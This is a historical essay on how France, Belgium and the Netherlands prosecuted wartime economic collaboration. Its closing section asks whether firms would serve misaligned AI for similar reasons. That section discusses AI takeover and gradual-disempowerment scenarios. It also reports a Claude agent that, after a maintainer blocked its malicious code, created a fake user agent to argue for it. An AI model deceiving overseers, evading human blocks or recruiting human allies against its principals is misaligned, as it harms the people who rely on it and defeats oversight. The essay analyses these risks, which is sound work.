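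By the end of 1950, the Treasury office at Vanves, outside Paris, had collected 33 percent of the confiscations and 8.5 percent of the fines it was responsible for, or 18.5 percent (about 78 million francs) of a combined 422 million. These rates imply that the committees had ordered about 172 million francs in confiscations and 250 million in fines. The rate for fines was low partly because the committees set some fines higher than they expected anyone to pay. Mouré and Grenard conclude that the effort had limited success but was necessary for fairness between taxpayers and to restore the authority of the state.

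Public support for punishing collaborators did not last. An official named Guyot reported in 1948 that no penalty had seemed too harsh for collaborators in 1945, but that people now sympathised with those accused of food offences. In 1947, people in several towns had attacked the committees' staff and records. Profits from Aryanized businesses played only a minor part in the committees' investigations.

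### Berliet

In September 1944 the authorities arrested Marius Berliet, who built trucks in Lyon. Yves Farge, the new government's commissioner for the region, put the company under an administrator, who ran it with the help of workers' committees. By his own count, Berliet had delivered about a fifteenth as many vehicles to the Germans as Renault had. In June 1946 the court sentenced him to two years in prison and confiscated his property.

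The scale of his deliveries evidently did not decide his treatment, since Citroën had delivered far more and stayed in private hands. But his family, unlike Renault's, recovered the company. The state had held it through administrative decisions, which the Conseil d'État ruled against in 1949, rather than through an ordinance with the force of a statute. The title of the historian Hervé Joly's study of the purge in the Rhône-Alpes region, which includes Lyon, describes the economic purge as real but temporary.

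### Article 115 in the Belgian military courts

Belgium tried economic collaboration cases in military courts, where civilian judges sat with army officers. The courts applied Article 115 of the penal code, and Ganshof directed the prosecutors. He rejected a proposal to let employers and trade unions help judge the cases because he did not want to weaken the state's monopoly on punishment. Unlike the French, the Belgians treated economic collaboration as an offence by employers and in principle did not prosecute workers.

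The surviving members of the Galopin Committee and their allies asked the returning government to make Galopin's doctrine the standard for prosecution, which would have protected most large companies. The attempt failed and led to open conflict with Ganshof, who denied that businessmen had any right to interpret the criminal law for themselves. Luyten found that, contrary to the usual view, Ganshof's office made economic collaboration a priority and assigned many staff to it. By 1 June 1945 the courts had sentenced 103 economic collaborators, up from 26 in March.

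According to *Onverwerkt verleden* (Dhondt and Huyse 1991), a history of collaboration and its punishment in Belgium, Article 115 was so broad that nobody could say exactly which transactions were criminal. On 25 May 1945 the government of Achille Van Acker narrowed it by decree. The new text adopted part of Galopin's doctrine and made it possible to punish employers who had acted against resistance by their workers or had asked the Germans to settle a labour dispute. Dhondt and Huyse point out that ministers settled the matter among themselves, without a public debate.

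A second problem was that Belgian law did not allow a company to be a defendant. Prosecutors had to charge its directors, even when the company was their real target. A conviction could bring prison, a fine, confiscation of the payment for goods sold to the Germans, and damages to the Belgian state. A director could be ordered to give up money that had gone to the company, even if he owned few of its shares. A decree of 20 September 1945 therefore allowed the courts to make the company contribute to its directors' fines, confiscations and damages. The state had gained the power to freeze suspected collaborators' assets only that January, so some companies had already had several months to move their money.

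Prosecutors opened 52,398 files under Article 115. They shelved 38,551, or 74 percent, and dropped proceedings in another 11,819. Only 2,011 cases, just under 4 percent, went to a court martial. By comparison, prosecutors sent about 15 percent of all the collaboration files they dealt with in 1945 to court. Dhondt and Huyse suspect the narrower definition contributed to the low figure but do not think its effect can be measured. Many of the files may also have been trivial, since any sale to a German could fall under the old text.

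Belgium never granted an amnesty, but according to Luyten's *Dealing with collaboration in Belgium after the Second World War* (2014), leniency measures from 1948 onward gradually removed most of the purge's real effects.

### Who was punished in Belgium

Keeping to Galopin's common line largely protected firms from prosecution. Luyten found that prosecutors pursued industrialists who had gone further than was usual in their trade, for example by filling a German order that their competitors had refused. Such orders were often very profitable. Starting a new line of business for the Germans, enlarging a plant or raising productivity could also lead to a charge.

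In one case, a court sentenced a shipbuilder in East Flanders to eight years in prison. He had lengthened the working day, introduced Sunday work and curbed sabotage. He had also brought in the Bedaux system, which timed and rated each worker's output, and his employees detested it. He could not expect the loyalty that workers showed to employers who had followed Galopin's policy. Those workers often felt that their employer had kept them fed and out of Germany, and few of them complained to the prosecutors.

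The steelmaker Ougrée-Marihaye, by contrast, had worked on a far larger scale, but it had broadly followed its industry's line and investigators found little to charge it with. Prosecutors compared each firm with others in its industry. This test made sense as evidence of free choice, because an employer who accepted what his competitors had refused could hardly claim that everyone had to accept it. But it could not show whether a whole industry had gone too far, and it penalised innovation. Luyten asks whether the trials slowed the modernisation of Belgian industry or reduced competition, but nobody has yet answered these questions.

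The prosecutors also lacked the German records that historians now use. These show that the general secretary of the Vlaams Economisch Verbond, a Flemish employers' association, had informed for the occupier. The military courts did not know this and brought no charges against the association's leaders, although the members who had collaborated most disappeared from its leadership after the war.

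### The Dutch courts and the ruling of 1948

The Netherlands had more bodies for judging collaborators than Belgium did, but fewer clear rules for deciding which should handle a case. Article 102 of the penal code banned aiding the enemy, and separate decrees set up special courts for serious cases, tribunals for lesser ones, and purge councils for business, which could remove people from their posts. Meihuizen found that the authorities distributed cases among these bodies haphazardly and prosecuted one man but not another who had done much the same.

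Of more than 30,000 economic cases, prosecutors took up about 6,000 and settled most of these out of court. About 600 came before a criminal court. The table compares economic cases with other collaboration cases, using Meihuizen's figures as cited by Faber in *Rechtspraak en totale oorlog*.

| What happened to the file | Economic cases | Other cases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Investigators did not complete it | 61% | 11% |
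| Prosecutors took it up | 18% | 51% |
| It lapsed | 21% | 38% |

Economic files were more than five times as likely as other files to remain unfinished. The investigators had little time and often knew little about business, while the suspects were experts in their own industries.

The highest of the Dutch special courts, the Bijzondere Raad van Cassatie, settled what counted as aid to the enemy only on 20 December 1948, in a case against J.S.C. Schoufour and F. Swarttouw. It reasoned that nations now fought wars collectively, with their whole economies. Aid to the enemy therefore included any deliberate cooperation with a German effort directly or indirectly connected with the war, if the Germans saw a military advantage in it and the cooperation strengthened their position. The goods did not have to be weapons. A manufacturer who had supplied furniture to the German navy argued that nobody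 wins a war with tables and chairs, but the judges rejected his defence.

The 1948 standard went much further than Galopin's ban on arms and munitions or General Winkelman's order of May 1940 against goods usable only for military operations. Under that standard, almost every firm with German orders had committed a crime.

### Duress and the interest of the company

Industrialists commonly said that they had acted under German pressure. Article 40 of the Dutch penal code excused acts committed under overwhelming force, but the courts almost never found that German threats or the general circumstances of the occupation met this standard. They held that pressure at the beginning could not excuse years of work. A manager whom Schrötter had threatened in June 1940, for example, could not rely on that threat to excuse his deliveries in 1943. Prosecutors made some allowance for the early months,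 since they charged nobody solely for conduct in 1940.

Klemann, by contrast, argues that once a businessman had accepted one German order, he could no longer refuse the next on grounds of conscience. This may describe how a German official would have treated him, but it does not explain why accepting the first order should excuse accepting later ones.

The other main defence was that the manager had stayed at his post to protect the company, its workers and its machines. Judges usually rejected it because it depended on a guess about what the Germans would have done if he had refused, and because he should have put the country's interest before the company's. D.J. Veegens, a judge on the highest special court who was known for his moderate views, thought that a citizen in wartime must be willing to risk his property if necessary, as a soldier risks his life.

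The judges' first reason was that nobody could prove a refusal would have led to dismissals or confiscation. This was true, but a prosecutor could not prove the opposite either, and the Germans had threatened both. Under the second reason, this did not matter, because a manager had to accept the loss even if he was right that refusal would ruin the firm. This standard was demanding and took little account of his employees, who would have lost their jobs without being asked.

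Few defendants had to meet this standard in court. The prosecution dropped the case against Jaffa's director, W.H. Cos, stating that his guilt was not of a kind that justified punishment. Meihuizen thinks the prosecutor chose this obscure wording to conceal that the evidence had proved Cos's guilt.

### Should there have been trials?

Klemann, Meihuizen and Faber debated the Dutch prosecutions in 2004, after Meihuizen published a history of them, *Noodzakelijk kwaad* ("Necessary evil").

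Klemann doubts that the trials made sense. He argues that in a total war both sides put everything they had into the fight. Even German orders for civilian goods freed factories in Germany to make arms, and a farmer who fed Dutch workers kept them fit to fill German orders. He therefore finds the distinction between the farmer and an arms maker emotionally understandable but with little rational basis. In his view, production and economic collaboration were the same thing, and stopping production was not realistic. Since the Netherlands also needed its producers after the war, he considers the prosecutions bound to fail and thinks it was a mistake to begin them.

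Meihuizen replies that total war made the legal case easier, as the ruling of 1948 shows. The penal code and the special decrees defined the offence, and a judge had to ask whether a businessman had broken the law, regardless of usual business practice or who businessmen expected to win the war. Meihuizen argues that the authorities failed in how they applied the law, because they put reconstruction first and so treated similar people differently.

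Klemann and the judges of 1948 both assumed that all production could help the German war effort. Klemann concluded that nobody should stand trial, while the judges concluded that almost anyone could. Neither conclusion follows, because a farmer and a maker of minesweeper parts may both have helped Germany, but the manufacturer helped it far more and his work was much less necessary for feeding the Dutch. Even the leading industrialists F.H. Fentener van Vlissingen and D.U. Stikker, whose view Meihuizen quotes, thought that one had to say no at some point, since otherwise one would have to grant every German demand.

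Meihuizen has the stronger case, but the law was less clear in 1940 than his reply suggests. The code prohibited aid to the enemy, yet no court had applied it to factories under occupation, and the authoritative interpretation came more than three years after the Germans had left. Still, the large industrialists knew they were taking a legal risk. They discussed their liability under Article 102 in the first weeks of the occupation and asked senior officials for advice that might protect them. After the war, prosecutors held the industrialists responsible for work such as extending airfields, but not the officials whose advice had seemed to permit it.

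The breadth of the 1948 definition also contributed to the unequal treatment that Meihuizen criticises. When a law covers nearly everyone and prosecutors can try only a few hundred people, the outcome depends on whom they choose. The Belgian decree of May 1945 reduced this problem by narrowing the offence, but in doing so it accepted much of what the industrialists had defined as normal.

Faber finds Meihuizen's main conclusions convincing but objects that his definition of punishment is too narrow. Dutch prosecutors could drop a case on conditions, which might include a payment with no upper limit. Many suspects had spent months in an internment camp before the authorities released them, sometimes because they had already suffered enough. Even an unconditional dismissal could be dishonourable if it stated that the man was guilty. Meihuizen accepts the point about detention but denies that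 he classed such cases as failures.

Faber also questions the statistics. Some figures count files and others count people, and one file could cover several suspects. Many lapsed files were duplicates, opened when two investigative units had each started a case against the same person. Leaving out all the lapsed economic files raises the share that prosecutors took up only from 18 to about 23 percent. Faber's stronger objection is that nobody has examined the unfinished files closely enough to know how many contained usable evidence. The figures therefore show that most suspects escaped prosecution, but not how many a court would have convicted.

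### Why reconstruction came first

The Dutch government regarded the punishment of business as a necessary evil, and Meihuizen finds that its only aim was to finish as soon as possible. It preferred purge councils and a tax on wartime gains to criminal trials. A broad majority in parliament agreed, and only the Communists and a few socialists and orthodox Protestants objected. Some members of the judiciary summed up the policy as putting foreign currency before justice.

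Belgium had similar reasons for leniency and an additional political one. Its economy depended on exports, which paid for imported food, and the port of Antwerp supplied the Allied armies. An investigation could tie up a company's assets and make it harder to do business abroad. Employers could also argue that Belgian firms would lose markets to foreign competitors if Belgium prosecuted more strictly than France and the Netherlands. This argument resembled Galopin's wartime concern for Belgium's competitive position.

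At the same time, Van Acker's government was introducing social security and wider bargaining between employers and unions. Some historians think he treated industrialists leniently to win their consent to these reforms. Luyten sees a problem with this explanation, because the men most closely associated with Galopin, who had the most to gain from leniency, were among the most reluctant to make social concessions. But Van Acker also had support from trade unionists in his party, who argued that workers and employers had agreed during the war to keep the factories running.

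Berliet and Renault both continued to make vehicles after the French state removed their owners, which shows that a government could punish an owner without stopping production. The Belgians and Dutch could have imprisoned more directors and kept their factories open under other managers. They would have lost those directors' knowledge and contacts, but this mattered less in a large company with many managers than in a family firm. If the needs of reconstruction protected employers from punishment, they should therefore have protected small employers most.

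### Small firms and large ones

In practice, large companies often fared better than small ones. Meihuizen writes that Dutch investigators usually arrested minor economic collaborators but only occasionally major ones, and that courts gave the minor offenders heavier sentences. Contemporaries' standard example was the corner greengrocer whom the law punished while sparing the factory director. Communist politicians called this class justice. Faber thinks the greengrocer's position needs more research. Meihuizen concedes that he studied it less than the industrialists' but stands by his conclusion on detention and sentences.

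In Belgium, by contrast, Ganshof told prosecutors in October 1944 not to pursue small economic collaborators or volunteers for work in Germany. Shopkeepers still faced public anger, because people had dealt with them every day and blamed them for selling scarce food to the rich. In the industrial province of Liège, the three recorded attacks on economic collaborators in the months after the liberation were on a farmer, an innkeeper and a greengrocer.

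Among manufacturers, Luyten traces the advantage of large Belgian firms to their decisions during the occupation. They had helped write the common policy by which prosecutors later judged everyone. They also had enough capital to refuse a compromising order or sell at a loss for a time, and the coal mines obtained public compensation for their losses on production for Germany without having to show the state their profits. A steelworks could send more than two-fifths of its output to German customers and still be typical of its industry. A small workshop that hired twenty men to make ammunition boxes was much easier to charge because it had grown and entered a new trade, although it had contributed far less to the German war effort.

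The French profits committees' procedures also put small traders at a disadvantage. If a business had no reliable accounts, a committee could choose its own method of estimating the illicit profit. Until April 1946, the person concerned had no right to see the evidence before the first decision. A large company with books and lawyers could dispute a figure line by line, while a butcher who had kept no records had little evidence to dispute the committee's estimate. But the lack of records could also protect him, because the committee first had to discover that he had made the money.

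## The debate over whether French firms were forced

French courts and purge commissions had to decide case by case whether a manufacturer could have refused German orders. Historians then wrote almost nothing about the question for decades. According to Lemmes, they first studied the Resistance and later Vichy's politics. In 1972 the American historian Robert Paxton showed that Vichy had wanted collaboration more than Germany had, but most research on companies dates from the 1990s or later.

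Some companies helped prolong the silence. *Les Archives des entreprises sous l'Occupation* (Joly, 2005) lists company histories that stop in 1939 or earlier, and one that begins in 1945. Some authors had good economic reasons for choosing these dates, such as a bankruptcy. But Renault at first asked its historian, Patrick Fridenson, to stop in 1936.

Henry Rousso was one of the first to study Vichy's organisation committees. In 1987 he asked whether the regime had pursued its economic reforms despite the occupier or thanks to it. Five years later he and Michel Margairaz reported that Vichy's own rules had constrained firms relatively little. This weakened the common defence that Vichy had made firms work for Germany, but managers could still blame the Germans and the shortages.

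### Who approached whom in 1940

Two books of the 1990s brought the argument to a wider public. In *Les patrons sous l'Occupation*, first published in 1995, the business journalists Hazera and Rochebrune (2013) ask whether everyone who ran a sizeable company was forced to work for Germany, and answer by examining individual employers. For example, Louis-Pierre Brice of Sainrapt et Brice and Jacques Foccart both did business with the Organisation Todt or the German navy, but Brice tested an invention with the navy while Foccart built a resistance network.

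Annie Lacroix-Riz, a Marxist historian, makes the strongest case that large firms chose to collaborate. In 1994 she submitted a long article to a French journal, which rejected it the next year. The text, reposted in *Les élites françaises et la collaboration économique* (Lacroix-Riz 2020), relies on the minutes of the French delegation to the armistice commission at Wiesbaden. Officials wrote these minutes in 1940 and 1941, before anyone had to defend their conduct. She found industrialists and bankers negotiating directly with their German counterparts while Vichy's officials struggled to keep control, which often left the French authorities as the "fifth wheel".

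She ranks these deals from least to most lasting: single orders, the sale of French assets elsewhere in occupied Europe, and joint companies with German shareholders. The chemical firms Kuhlmann, Rhône-Poulenc and Ugine entered joint companies with the German giant IG Farben or its subsidiaries. Péchiney, the aluminium and chemicals producer, was clearly reluctant to share ownership, although it too contributed to German war production.

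The American judges who tried IG Farben's directors at Nuremberg found that the Germans had coerced the French owners into joining the dyestuffs company Francolor, in which Kuhlmann was the main French partner. Each deal therefore has to be examined separately, even though a joint company might seem better evidence of free choice than an order for goods, since a factory needs customers to keep running but rarely needs a German co-owner.

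Lacroix-Riz also attacked the approach that Rousso and Dominique Barjot, a historian of public works, had proposed in 1992. They wanted to study relations between French and German industrialists "as such", and to get past the choice between collaboration and resistance. She replied that businessmen had themselves spoken of collaboration in 1940, and had claimed to be resisters only after the liberation. In her view, the new approach repeated the themes of the managers' defence files. She pointed out that Total's director of information had contributed an article full of praise for the oil company's predecessor to Barjot and Rousso's collection.

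Lacroix-Riz's warning about company influence is fair, and so is her defence of the word. But what businessmen called their conduct in 1940 does not establish how free they were. The Wiesbaden minutes cover only about the first eighteen months and mainly concern large companies and banks. They are evidence of who took the initiative, but offer little on what would have happened to a firm that stayed away or tried to withdraw in 1943. She developed the argument in *Industriels et banquiers français sous l'Occupation* (1999), which she later rewrote completely for a second edition.

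### The company archives open

In January 2002 the French national research centre (CNRS) set up a research group on firms under the occupation, according to Mouré (2006). Beltran (2006) says the group aimed to get beyond two easy positions: the firms' claim that they had merely survived, and the blanket verdict that employers had collaborated.

The group's members had better access to company papers than earlier writers. Most companies had refused Hazera and Rochebrune access or left their letters unanswered, with Total a rare exception. Lacroix-Riz thought that employers had systematically destroyed or removed their records. Fridenson objected that companies would have no reason to keep emptied archives closed. Mouré attributes the improvement partly to new laws, but more to takeovers and bankruptcies, which passed old records to owners with less to hide.

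Joly questions how independent historians can be when they need a company's permission to see its archives, and cites a study of the road builder SACER as an example of the risk that work a company dislikes will go unpublished. Many of the firms that collaborated most also destroyed their papers. Company archives can therefore make business look more reluctant to collaborate than it was. Purge files, which Lacroix-Riz and Lemmes both use, overrepresent firms under suspicion.

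Lacroix-Riz, who took part in the group's 2003 conference, answers Rousso's question in *Les comités d'organisation et l'Allemagne* (2004), where she argues that the committees existed "thanks to" the occupier. Her best evidence is a list from November 1940 showing that the German military administration had already approved the heads of the committees for cars, foundries, steel tubes and several other trades. Other contributors put more weight on French reasoning, and German approval of an appointment is weak evidence of French motives.

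### Three decisions

François Marcot's term "forced adaptation" comes from an essay on what made an employer a resister. The essay appeared in *L'Occupation, l'Etat français et les entreprises*, the proceedings of a 1999 conference at Besançon, edited by Dard, Daumas and Marcot. The term suits Campenon Bernard, which stayed at Brest under threat of requisition.

Marcel Boldorf's chapter *Forced Collaboration, Entrepreneurial Strategies, and Their Long-Term Effects in France* (2016) refers to both compulsion and choice in its title. The best evidence that firms were forced is German control of materials and markets. In the same volume, White writes of the "general collaboration" of the remaining French elite. *Histoire économique de Vichy* (Grenard, Le Bot and Perrin, 2017) is an accessible general history that covers companies together with the state.

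A firm's conduct can be divided into three decisions: whether to work for Germany, how much work to do, and how to do it. A builder with no real alternative to a German contract might still decide freely to double the size of his firm or to send his men to Germany. The term "forced collaboration" therefore makes sense even if collaboration has to be partly voluntary, as it does for Lemmes. He concludes that many construction firms may have had to work for the Germans to survive, but could often choose how much they did and almost always how they did it.

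He bases this on the building industry, which accounted for as much as half of the work French industry did for the Germans. The 10 billion marks of German orders mentioned earlier exclude building. At least 1,000 to 1,500 French firms did this building work. The Germans drew mainly on France's roughly 3,000 public works companies rather than its 161,000 building businesses, most of which were small.

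### Whether to work for the Germans

German projects accounted for about half of the construction industry's turnover in 1942 and 80 percent in the first half of 1944. A builder who refused German work could therefore compete for about half of the market in 1942, but only a fifth in early 1944. Barjot (1992), in *L'industrie française des travaux publics (1940-1945)*, found that overall activity also fell steeply and only German work grew.

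Even so, French builders could turn down German companies without punishment. Campenon Bernard and even Sainrapt et Brice refused some offers or chose among them. Campenon Bernard's position at Brest was harder, because leaving would have meant abandoning machines on a site that the German navy already controlled. The Germans also valued both companies' skills, so they had reason to treat them carefully.

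Barjot and Bruno Jégou report in Joly's volume that one large builder, the reinforced-concrete specialist Grands travaux en béton armé, refused to collaborate and went almost completely dormant. Its head, Paul-Maurice Tricon, left in February 1941 to join de Gaulle in London and ended the war as a general. His reputation helped the company afterwards, and it did much of its postwar work rebuilding Le Havre and other places, but few owners in 1941 could have counted on such a reward.

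Hersent and Fougerolle, which survived without significant German orders, were also unusual. Hersent had been the second-largest public works group in France in 1939, and both companies had projects in countries such as Argentina, Ireland and Portugal. This foreign work may have made it easier for them to refuse German orders. Refusal would have been harder for a builder that had worked only for French towns and ministries.

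### How much work to do

In 1947 the CGT's building workers' federation published a list of the ten public works firms that had done the most for Germany. Barjot and Jégou compare some of these firms' average annual turnover during the occupation with their 1939 turnover.

| Firm | German work (million francs) | Turnover compared with 1939 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compagnie française de bâtiment et de travaux publics (CFBTP) | 525 | 26.5 times |
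| Sablières et entreprises | 270 | 8.7 times |
| Sainrapt et Brice | 270 | 1.25 times |

The total value of a firm's German work is a poor guide to how eagerly it sought that work. Sablières et entreprises and Sainrapt et Brice did the same amount, but Sablières et entreprises became a large firm through the occupation, while Sainrapt et Brice was already large. Grands travaux de Marseille, the largest public works company before the war, came tenth on the list with 231 million francs of German work, but this was only 36 percent of its turnover.

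Building prices rose 4.4 times between 1939 and 1945, so Sainrapt et Brice probably did less work in real terms than before the war. This is hard to reconcile with Lemmes's statement that the firm's work on the Atlantic Wall led to an impressive expansion, unless the growth came late or was mainly in equipment and workforce. CFBTP grew enormously even after allowing for inflation, but it was founded only in 1939, so its low starting point exaggerates its growth.

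Growth on this scale went well beyond what survival required. CFBTP's head, Louis Gaertner, also founded a company in Nuremberg to carry out German contracts in France, because German firms operating there had more favourable tax and labour rules. Many others entered the industry for the same opportunities. By March 1945 France had almost 20 percent more public works companies than in 1939, although there was less work. A firm founded in 1942 had no prewar plant or workforce to save, so this cannot have been the reason for founding it.

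### How to do it

French companies usually worked as subcontractors to German ones, which supervised them, kept most of the profit and often paid late. Sainrapt et Brice started as a subcontractor to the German builder Julius Berger at Le Tréport in 1942. German companies rarely offered French firms partnerships, but Pierre Brice wanted a better position, and the firm later signed two partnership contracts with Hochtief, one of Germany's largest builders, for work in the Reich.

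Sainrapt et Brice's partnerships in Germany are stronger evidence of willing collaboration than its turnover. The threat of requisition may explain why the company began working for the German navy in 1941, but it cannot explain these partnerships. After the war the company stood trial and lost the right to bid for public contracts.

Other firms sent only their workers. In December 1942 the Entreprise générale de travaux publics decided to provide 200 men for a group of German companies building locks on the Danube. Lemmes describes most French construction work in Germany as little more than hiring out labour. The Germans obliged no firm to do this, so companies that did so chose to help meet Germany's labour shortage, whether or not their workers had a choice.

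A manager could also use his freedom to work against the Germans. The firm Desplats et Lefèvre built fortifications at Dieppe and an airfield for the German air force at Beauvais. Jean Desplats, one of its two heads, sent London information about these works while his men were building them.

Most firms gladly used the freedom that loose German supervision gave them. They could hide young men from the labour draft or drive their workers harder. Lemmes leaves open how firms generally treated their workers, which would be a better measure of their intentions than whether they signed the contract.

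### Why early contracts were hard to leave

Many French builders already knew their German partners. Under the Dawes Plan of 1924, Germany could pay part of its reparations for the First World War in kind, and French and German companies built public works together in France and its colonies. The Germans therefore knew in 1940 which French firms had the machines and engineers they needed. Lemmes suggests that resuming an old partnership also made it easier for a French manager to start working with the occupier.

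The French firm Campenon Bernard had worked with Julius Berger, a German firm, between the wars. It became Berger's subcontractor at Brest under threat of requisition, but the two firms later formed a joint venture, Bergcamp, which worked on the submarine base at Bordeaux.

Earlier ties with a German company did not necessarily lead a French firm into close collaboration. In the spring of 1941 the Société de construction des Batignolles asked a former partner, Dyckerhoff & Widmann, to help it recover money from its business in occupied Yugoslavia. The German company hoped to take 30 percent of Batignolles' capital. Batignolles lost interest that year, when the new Croatian state began to wind up the business itself, and the plan went no further. Batignolles could withdraw because it had not yet committed any men or machines.

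Withdrawal became riskier once work had begun. Suppose a builder takes 150 men and its excavators to a German airfield in 1941. If it leaves within a few months, it loses the contract but can still find French work. By 1943 most French sites have closed, the Germans may confiscate idle machines, and the younger men risk deportation if they leave the airfield. Leaving now endangers the whole firm and its workers, although nobody has issued a new threat.

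German contractors also had an interest in keeping their subcontractors. The builder Rittmann repeatedly reminded its French subcontractor, Canal et Schuhl, that both needed to finish on time to get more orders from the Organisation Todt. Some German firms intervened to stop the authorities from taking French subcontractors' workers, which gave those subcontractors another reason to stay. From February 1944 the Organisation Todt was supposed to assign subcontractors itself. Even German companies could not withdraw from its sites at will.

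Early contracts did not bind every firm to keep working for the Germans. Purge files include companies that did substantial German work in 1940 and 1941 but took no part in the Atlantic Wall. Withdrawal was therefore possible until at least 1942, and a manager who was still expanding his German business that year could not blame this entirely on a decision made in the confusion of 1940.

### Can construction stand for other industries?

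The evidence that builders could safely refuse German work is the hardest to apply to other industries, because builders still had French customers until 1942. Carmakers had far less choice, since most of their vehicles already went to the Germans in 1940. A carmaker that refused would have had to close most of its factory within months.

The Germans could also take over a factory more easily than a building firm. They could easily requisition a builder's cranes and lorries, but much of the firm's value lay in engineers and crews who moved from site to site. A car plant's machines, stocks and workers were all in one place, so its owner risked losing control of all of them at once if the Germans put in their own managers, as they did in Renault's tank workshops.

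Builders were also easier to replace. If one refused to pour concrete at Dieppe, another could usually do it, so the Germans had little reason to punish a refusal. They had more reason to press a company that made something few others could supply, although such a company could bargain harder.

Builders lacked one excuse that most manufacturers had. A shoemaker or a truck company could say it was making its usual goods, but submarine bases and coastal bunkers were plainly military. Many builders accepted such contracts anyway, often while refusing was still fairly safe, which counts against the view that French firms worked for Germany only under compulsion.

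Sébastien Durand's thesis on the Bordeaux region, *Les entreprises de la Gironde occupée (1940-1944)* (2014), covers a wider range of trades. Firms there looked for alternatives to German work by using substitute materials, changing their products or selling on the black market. Yet few employers could avoid deciding whether to offer their services to the occupier. Many did offer them, though how much they offered varied with the trade and the stage of the war. The Germans drew on former suppliers of the French armed forces, but even more on the region's timber, resin and wine. A wine merchant could still sell to French drinkers, legally or not, whereas an arms supplier had lost its main customer when France stopped fighting.

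## Whether firms would serve an AI-dominated economy for the same reasons

Many French building firms worked for Germany while refusing was still fairly safe. They did it to keep their crews, machines and place in the market, and few cared about Germany's aims. Firms might one day serve misaligned AI systems, which pursue aims their makers and users did not intend, for the same reasons. If such systems controlled a firm's main customers, its materials or the services it runs on, its managers might keep supplying those systems so the firm could survive.

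Some steps in this argument come from writers on AI. Andrew Critch described in 2021 how competition could push companies to hand their decisions to software. Jan Kulveit and his co-authors argued in 2025 that people could lose influence over the economy without any AI system seizing power. Ajeya Cotra has written that governments may come to depend on AI that nobody controls. The last step, that managers would keep supplying such a system even after learning it was dangerous, is an inference from the wartime evidence.

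### Critch's production web

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, imagined software that first advises managers and then does most of their work. Companies that do not use it fall behind. The mostly automated ones, in industries such as materials, construction and utilities, trade more and more with each other, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. They sell people large quantities of cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that they have done any harm.

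Board members can no longer tell whether the companies are "serving or merely appeasing humanity". By the time people are sure, they depend on the companies too much to stop them. The companies eventually use up the land, water and air that people need to live.

Critch told several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, engineers lose their jobs before managers, and in another, banks automate too. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that continues no matter who carries out each step. In his example, a group is walking to a restaurant, and if one person wanders off, the others keep going and he catches up. Dutch builders faced a similar situation in 1940, when the Germans told those who hesitated over airfield work that another contractor would do it.

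A board might tell its company's software to stop asking for approval, because waiting for answers made the company slower than its rivals. Even if every board wanted all of them to slow down, each might be afraid to go first. This possibility weakens the objection that software built to serve a company's owners would go on serving them and would warn the board if things were going wrong.

In one version, governments could shut down the production web only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them to survive. Those people are similar to the managers of 1940 because they need the companies but don't share their aims. The resemblance ends once the web needs nothing from outside, because it then has no human suppliers left to collaborate with it. If firms ever serve misaligned AI, they will do so earlier, when AI controls much of the demand but still needs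 factories that people run.

### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and his co-authors extended the argument beyond companies in "Gradual Disempowerment". As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces people's labour and their part in economic decisions, produces much of their culture, and comes to run the state's bureaucracy. Without any system rebelling, institutions slowly stop serving human interests, partly because a state that no longer needs its citizens' work has less reason to look after them.

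In a reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the researcher Tom Davidson accepts that this could strip most people of power but doubts that it could do so to everyone. If AI did all the work, the income would go to the people who owned the capital, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned. The leaders of a few countries and companies would have strong reasons to avoid their own downfall and would be few enough to reach an agreement. Davidson thinks the convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of people in charge.

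*Also very rough response*, a comment defending the paper, rejects this under the usual meaning of alignment, roughly that a system does what its developer wants and approves of. It also expresses doubt that owning shares in the whole economy would be enough to protect people.

Davidson's main objection does not affect the hypothesis about suppliers, because that hypothesis assumes misaligned AI from the start. Under that assumption, ownership is also a weaker safeguard than he suggests. Ford kept its 52 percent of Ford-Werke throughout the war, but from 1942 a German trustee held its powers as owner. Davidson's point about agreement is harder to answer. The Galopin Committee showed that a few men could keep heavy industry to a common policy, although they used that policy to regulate deliveries to Germany and never to stop them.

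Davidson also gives the strongest version he can of the argument he doubts. In it, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and people gain an advantage by using systems that partly pursue goals of their own. Cautious investors dislike these systems but use them anyway to keep their share of the wealth, which is very close to what historians of the occupation call accommodation. People also adopt beliefs that justify what they do. The wartime evidence suggests that this last step is unnecessary, because few managers became Nazis and their factories still supplied the Germans.

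Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. They include feedback that makes the danger worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, such as protest and political conflict. Occupied France only partly supports his objection. French industry filled a larger share of its German orders in 1943 than before, despite strikes, sabotage and mass evasion of the labour draft. Opposition can grow while suppliers keep filling orders, especially if the people who resist are not the ones who sign the contracts.

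### Warnings of a takeover in 2026

A more recent forecast leaves less time for gradual change. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development does not slow. He expects that people would have very little chance of competing with or controlling such systems.

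In lectures in Toronto the same month, Christiano said that an AI system working against a company or a government could "recruit human allies" or play people with conflicting goals off against each other. A supplier could be such an ally without knowing it. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) also reports Christiano's view that if a government tried to shut the system down, the public might not know whether to blame AI, the government or a technology company for the trouble.

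*'Sock puppets'* (Field 2026) describes how a Claude agent, running on an Anthropic model, posted malicious code to a software project during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. When the project's human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a second agent that posed as a user of the product and argued that the request was reasonable. An AI purchasing agent could invent a satisfied customer or a competing bidder in the same way.

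Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, thinks it unlikely that rogue AI will overthrow governments by military force. He quotes Cotra's contrary view that "governments and militaries may fully depend on these systems" once AI agents control an AI company's operations. Steckler's doubts about force matter here because German orders always had an army behind them, but those doubts count for less against a system that pays for what it needs.

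### How much business depends on AI

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, reports from a US Census Bureau survey that 25.0 percent of American workplaces use AI. The share is above 60 percent in computing and publishing, while growth has slowed among workplaces with fewer than ten employees. He writes that "another" 28.2 percent expect to use AI within six months, but this figure probably includes current users. Actual use is 2.3 points higher than firms had predicted six months earlier, so they must have predicted about 22.7 percent, which makes sense only as a total.

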